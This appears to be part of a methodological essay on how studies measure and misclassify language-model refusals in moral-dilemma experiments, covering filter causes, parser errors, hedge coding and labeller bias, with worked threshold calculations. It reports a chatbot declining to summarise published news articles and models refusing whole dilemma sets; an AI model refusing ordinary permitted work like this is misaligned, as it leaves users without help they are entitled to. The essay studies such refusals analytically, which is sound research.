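Even a block with a message may explain very little. *Silenced by Design* (El Touny, 2026) describes how Microsoft's Copilot declined to summarise two published pieces on the use of AI in the war in Gaza, citing "blocked content", while three other companies' chatbots summarised them. El Touny files this one block under three categories of refusal: the developer's policy, dangerous information and graphic material. This is a single anecdote, but an analyst sorting blocks by cause would also have difficulty telling which category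 applied.

The categories come from a taxonomy by von Recum and colleagues, which also separates refusals where a model should not answer from those where it cannot. In the paintings experiment, a model might decline because the prompt doesn't identify the paintings at risk. Adding that detail could remove the refusal, but it probably wouldn't if the model refuses to weigh a life against art.

Repeating identical prompts can help show whether a filter reads the prompt or the reply. For example, Opus 5.5 refused the bare gambles 33% of the time. If the filter always blocked the same third of the sure amounts, it probably read only the prompt. If it blocked a third of the calls at every amount, it either was partly random or read something that varied between calls, such as the reply. The published rates combine all the sure amounts, so they fit both patterns.

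A researcher could also send the same text and ask the model to translate the two options into French instead of choosing between them. If the filter blocked the translations just as often, the refusals would probably not depend on the choice.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) gives an example of refusals that seem to depend on the subject of the question. Huang put twenty moral dilemmas to ten models in 23 configurations, making 1.35 million calls, and flagged 4.30% of them as refusals. Most of these concerned two dilemmas about a vet, which Huang left out of the main analysis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused both dilemmas every time, whether Huang reversed the question by changing "approve" to "oppose" or by rewriting the whole question. One would expect this if the subject triggered the refusals, but it is weak evidence against other influences, because at a refusal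 rate of 100% no wording or answer can draw more refusals than another.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals depended heavily on its reasoning settings. When asked to rate the courses of action in the vet dilemmas, it refused 471 to 479 of 480 calls with reasoning off or at low effort, but none of 480 when Huang gave it a fixed reasoning budget. With that budget, the median call across all the dilemmas used only seven reasoning tokens, so longer reasoning probably doesn't explain the change. A difference in how the provider handled such requests seems more plausible.

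Sonnet 4.6 also began refusing these dilemmas between two rounds of data collection. If a researcher asked about small numbers of paintings in July and large numbers in August, a change like this would make refusal appear to depend on the number of paintings. It is safer to mix all the amounts in each session and keep the settings fixed.

### Answers mistaken for refusals

Some of the flagged replies in Huang's data did engage with the question. Of 121 flagged replies from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 118 discussed the dilemma but declined to put a moral judgment on a numeric scale. Two assisted-suicide dilemmas accounted for 81 of them. Huang calls this a failure to follow the format and notes that the distinction doesn't change the estimates, because neither these replies nor refusals receive a score. But a study of how often models refuse would greatly overstate the rate if it counted all 121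 as refusals, since only three failed to engage with the question.

A parser can also record an answer as missing when the model gave a clear one. On the main yes-or-no questions, Huang's strict parser failed to read 2,400 of 6,912 replies from Sonnet 4.6 at maximum effort. All but one contained a usable answer, which the model had put in bold or italics with the full stop inside the markers. The parser's success rate varied with question wording and option order, from 44% to 78% across combinations, and was lower on dilemmas where the model's ratings of the two courses of action were close.

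An analyst who counted the unparsed replies as refusals would conclude that Sonnet 4.6 avoids close calls, as in case B. Dropping those replies could make the model's choices look more decisive than they are. Huang reran the analysis with a more lenient parser and found the same direction for each bias.

In another part of the study, models stated a decision in their own words, so their replies had to be coded instead of parsed. Two other language models coded each reply as favouring one course, favouring the other or making no clear commitment. The coders agreed on 99.30% of the replies that both scored. They never picked opposite sides in the 22,471 replies that both read as a decision, and all 159 disagreements were about whether the reply contained a decision.

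The high overall agreement comes mostly from easy cases. Given these figures, the two coders can have agreed that a reply was uncommitted at most about 250 times. So they disagreed on roughly 40% or more of the replies that at least one of them called uncommitted. Such replies were rare because the prompts asked for a decision. An experiment that lets models hedge freely would probably have many more.

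### Hedges about the trolley problem

In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave a small open-weight model 31 versions of the trolley problem, in which diverting a runaway trolley kills one person but saves five. Fifteen versions changed the switching mechanism and sixteen changed details about the people. The researchers coded 19 replies as recommending intervention, one as recommending against it and 11 as giving no definite recommendation. The model's stated confidence was lower in several versions that changed details about the people.

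Keeping hedges as a separate category is sensible, but coders can easily disagree about which replies belong in it. Two invented examples are "Many people would pull the lever, though it is a deeply personal decision" and "I lean toward pulling it, with great reluctance." A coder who wants a firm recommendation would class both as hedges, while a more generous coder would count the second as a choice, and perhaps the first as well.

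Only one definite answer opposed intervention, so small disagreements about how to code the hedges can change the estimate. Dropping the 11 hedges gives 95% support for intervention (19 of 20). If a second coder found a lean in six of the hedges, three in each direction, support would fall to 85% (22 of 26). Counting all 11 as opposing intervention would give 61% (19 of 31).

Dasdan and colleagues kept only one reply to each prompt, so the data also can't show which versions caused the hedging. A model that hedged at random 35% of the time would produce about 11 hedges in 31 replies, whatever the prompts contained. Every version sets one life against five, so the data can't be used to estimate a threshold either.

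### How an error in labelling moves the threshold

In a hypothetical case, the earlier model with a threshold of 1,000 paintings and a slope of 2 never declines to choose. When it picks the paintings, it often adds a long apology about the person. An automatic labeller mistakes 20% of the answers that pick the paintings for hedges, but only 2% of those that pick the life, and the analyst drops every answer labelled a hedge.

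The formula for dropping refusals applies here too, because it makes no difference to the remaining counts whether the model withheld an answer or the labeller removed it. With rG = 0.20 and rL = 0.02,

estimated log threshold = 3 + (1/2) ln(0.98 / 0.80) = 3.10

The estimate is therefore about 1,260 paintings, an error of 26% even though the model never hedges. With a slope of 1, the estimate would be about 1,600.

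A routine accuracy check might not show that a labeller removes one kind of answer more often than the other. Of 100 replies at N = 1,000, the labeller records 49 choices of the life and 40 of the paintings, and wrongly records the other 11 as hedges, so its accuracy is 89%. A labeller that wrongly removed 11% of each kind of answer would be equally accurate at that N but would leave the threshold at 1,000. Researchers should therefore report a labeller's error rate separately for each option.

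Mistaking hedges for choices can distort the estimate more. Suppose the model hedges 40% of the time, regardless of N or what it would have chosen, and the labeller reads half of the hedges as choices of the life because they end with a remark about the value of people. With correct labels, dropping the hedges would give an estimate of 1,000 paintings. The faulty labels raise it to about 2,220, where the life and the paintings each get 40% of the replies.

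A mislabelled answer can be recovered because it is still in the file, unlike a choice that the model never stated. In the first example, rereading the 11 answers mislabelled as hedges at N = 1,000 would recover ten choices of the paintings and one of the life, which would bring the count back to 50 for each option.

### Patterns that would identify the cause

Counts from a single pair of goods can't distinguish refusals that depend only on N from refusals that depend on the answer the model would otherwise give, but changing the good can help. Suppose a researcher replaces the original paintings with printed reproductions, and the model's threshold rises from 1,000 to 100,000. With a slope of 2, the refusal rates would change as follows. The second row uses the refusal band from case B, and the third assumes that the model refuses in 60% of the cases where it would otherwise choose the good.

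| What refusal depends on | Paintings, N = 1,000 | Paintings, N = 100,000 | Reproductions, N = 1,000 | Reproductions, N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N only | 30% | 59% | 30% | 59% |
| Closeness of the options | 46% | 4% | 4% | 46% |
| The would-be answer | 30% | 59% | 1% | 30% |

When reproductions replace the original good, refusals that depend on N occur at the same values of N as before. Refusals given when the model would otherwise choose the good almost disappear at N = 1,000, because the model would now save the person. If refusals depend on how close the choice is, their peak moves with the threshold.

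The test assumes that the word "reproductions" doesn't itself trigger or prevent refusals, so trying several goods would be wise. Forced answers to the same questions would provide a separate check, within the limits already described.

A researcher can test for an effect of wording by changing only the phrasing or the order and keeping N and both goods the same. If the refusal rate changes but the life and the paintings keep the same shares of the remaining choices, wording is the likely cause. In the autonomy task, Opus 5.5's refusals clearly changed with the order, but the paper gives no indifference points for Opus 5.5, so its remaining choices might have changed too.

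None of these studies shows that refusals depend on the answer the model would have given, but none was designed to test this. In Mikaelson and colleagues' bare gambles, neither the expected value nor the spread of the outcomes explained the refusals, which counts against a simple effect of the stakes. If they published the refusal rate at each sure amount, their data could also be used to test whether the model refuses more often when the gamble and the sure amount are close in value. Opus 5.5 has no reliable indifference point to compare those rates with, but a cluster of refusals at sure amounts near the gamble's expected value would be good evidence that close calls caused them.
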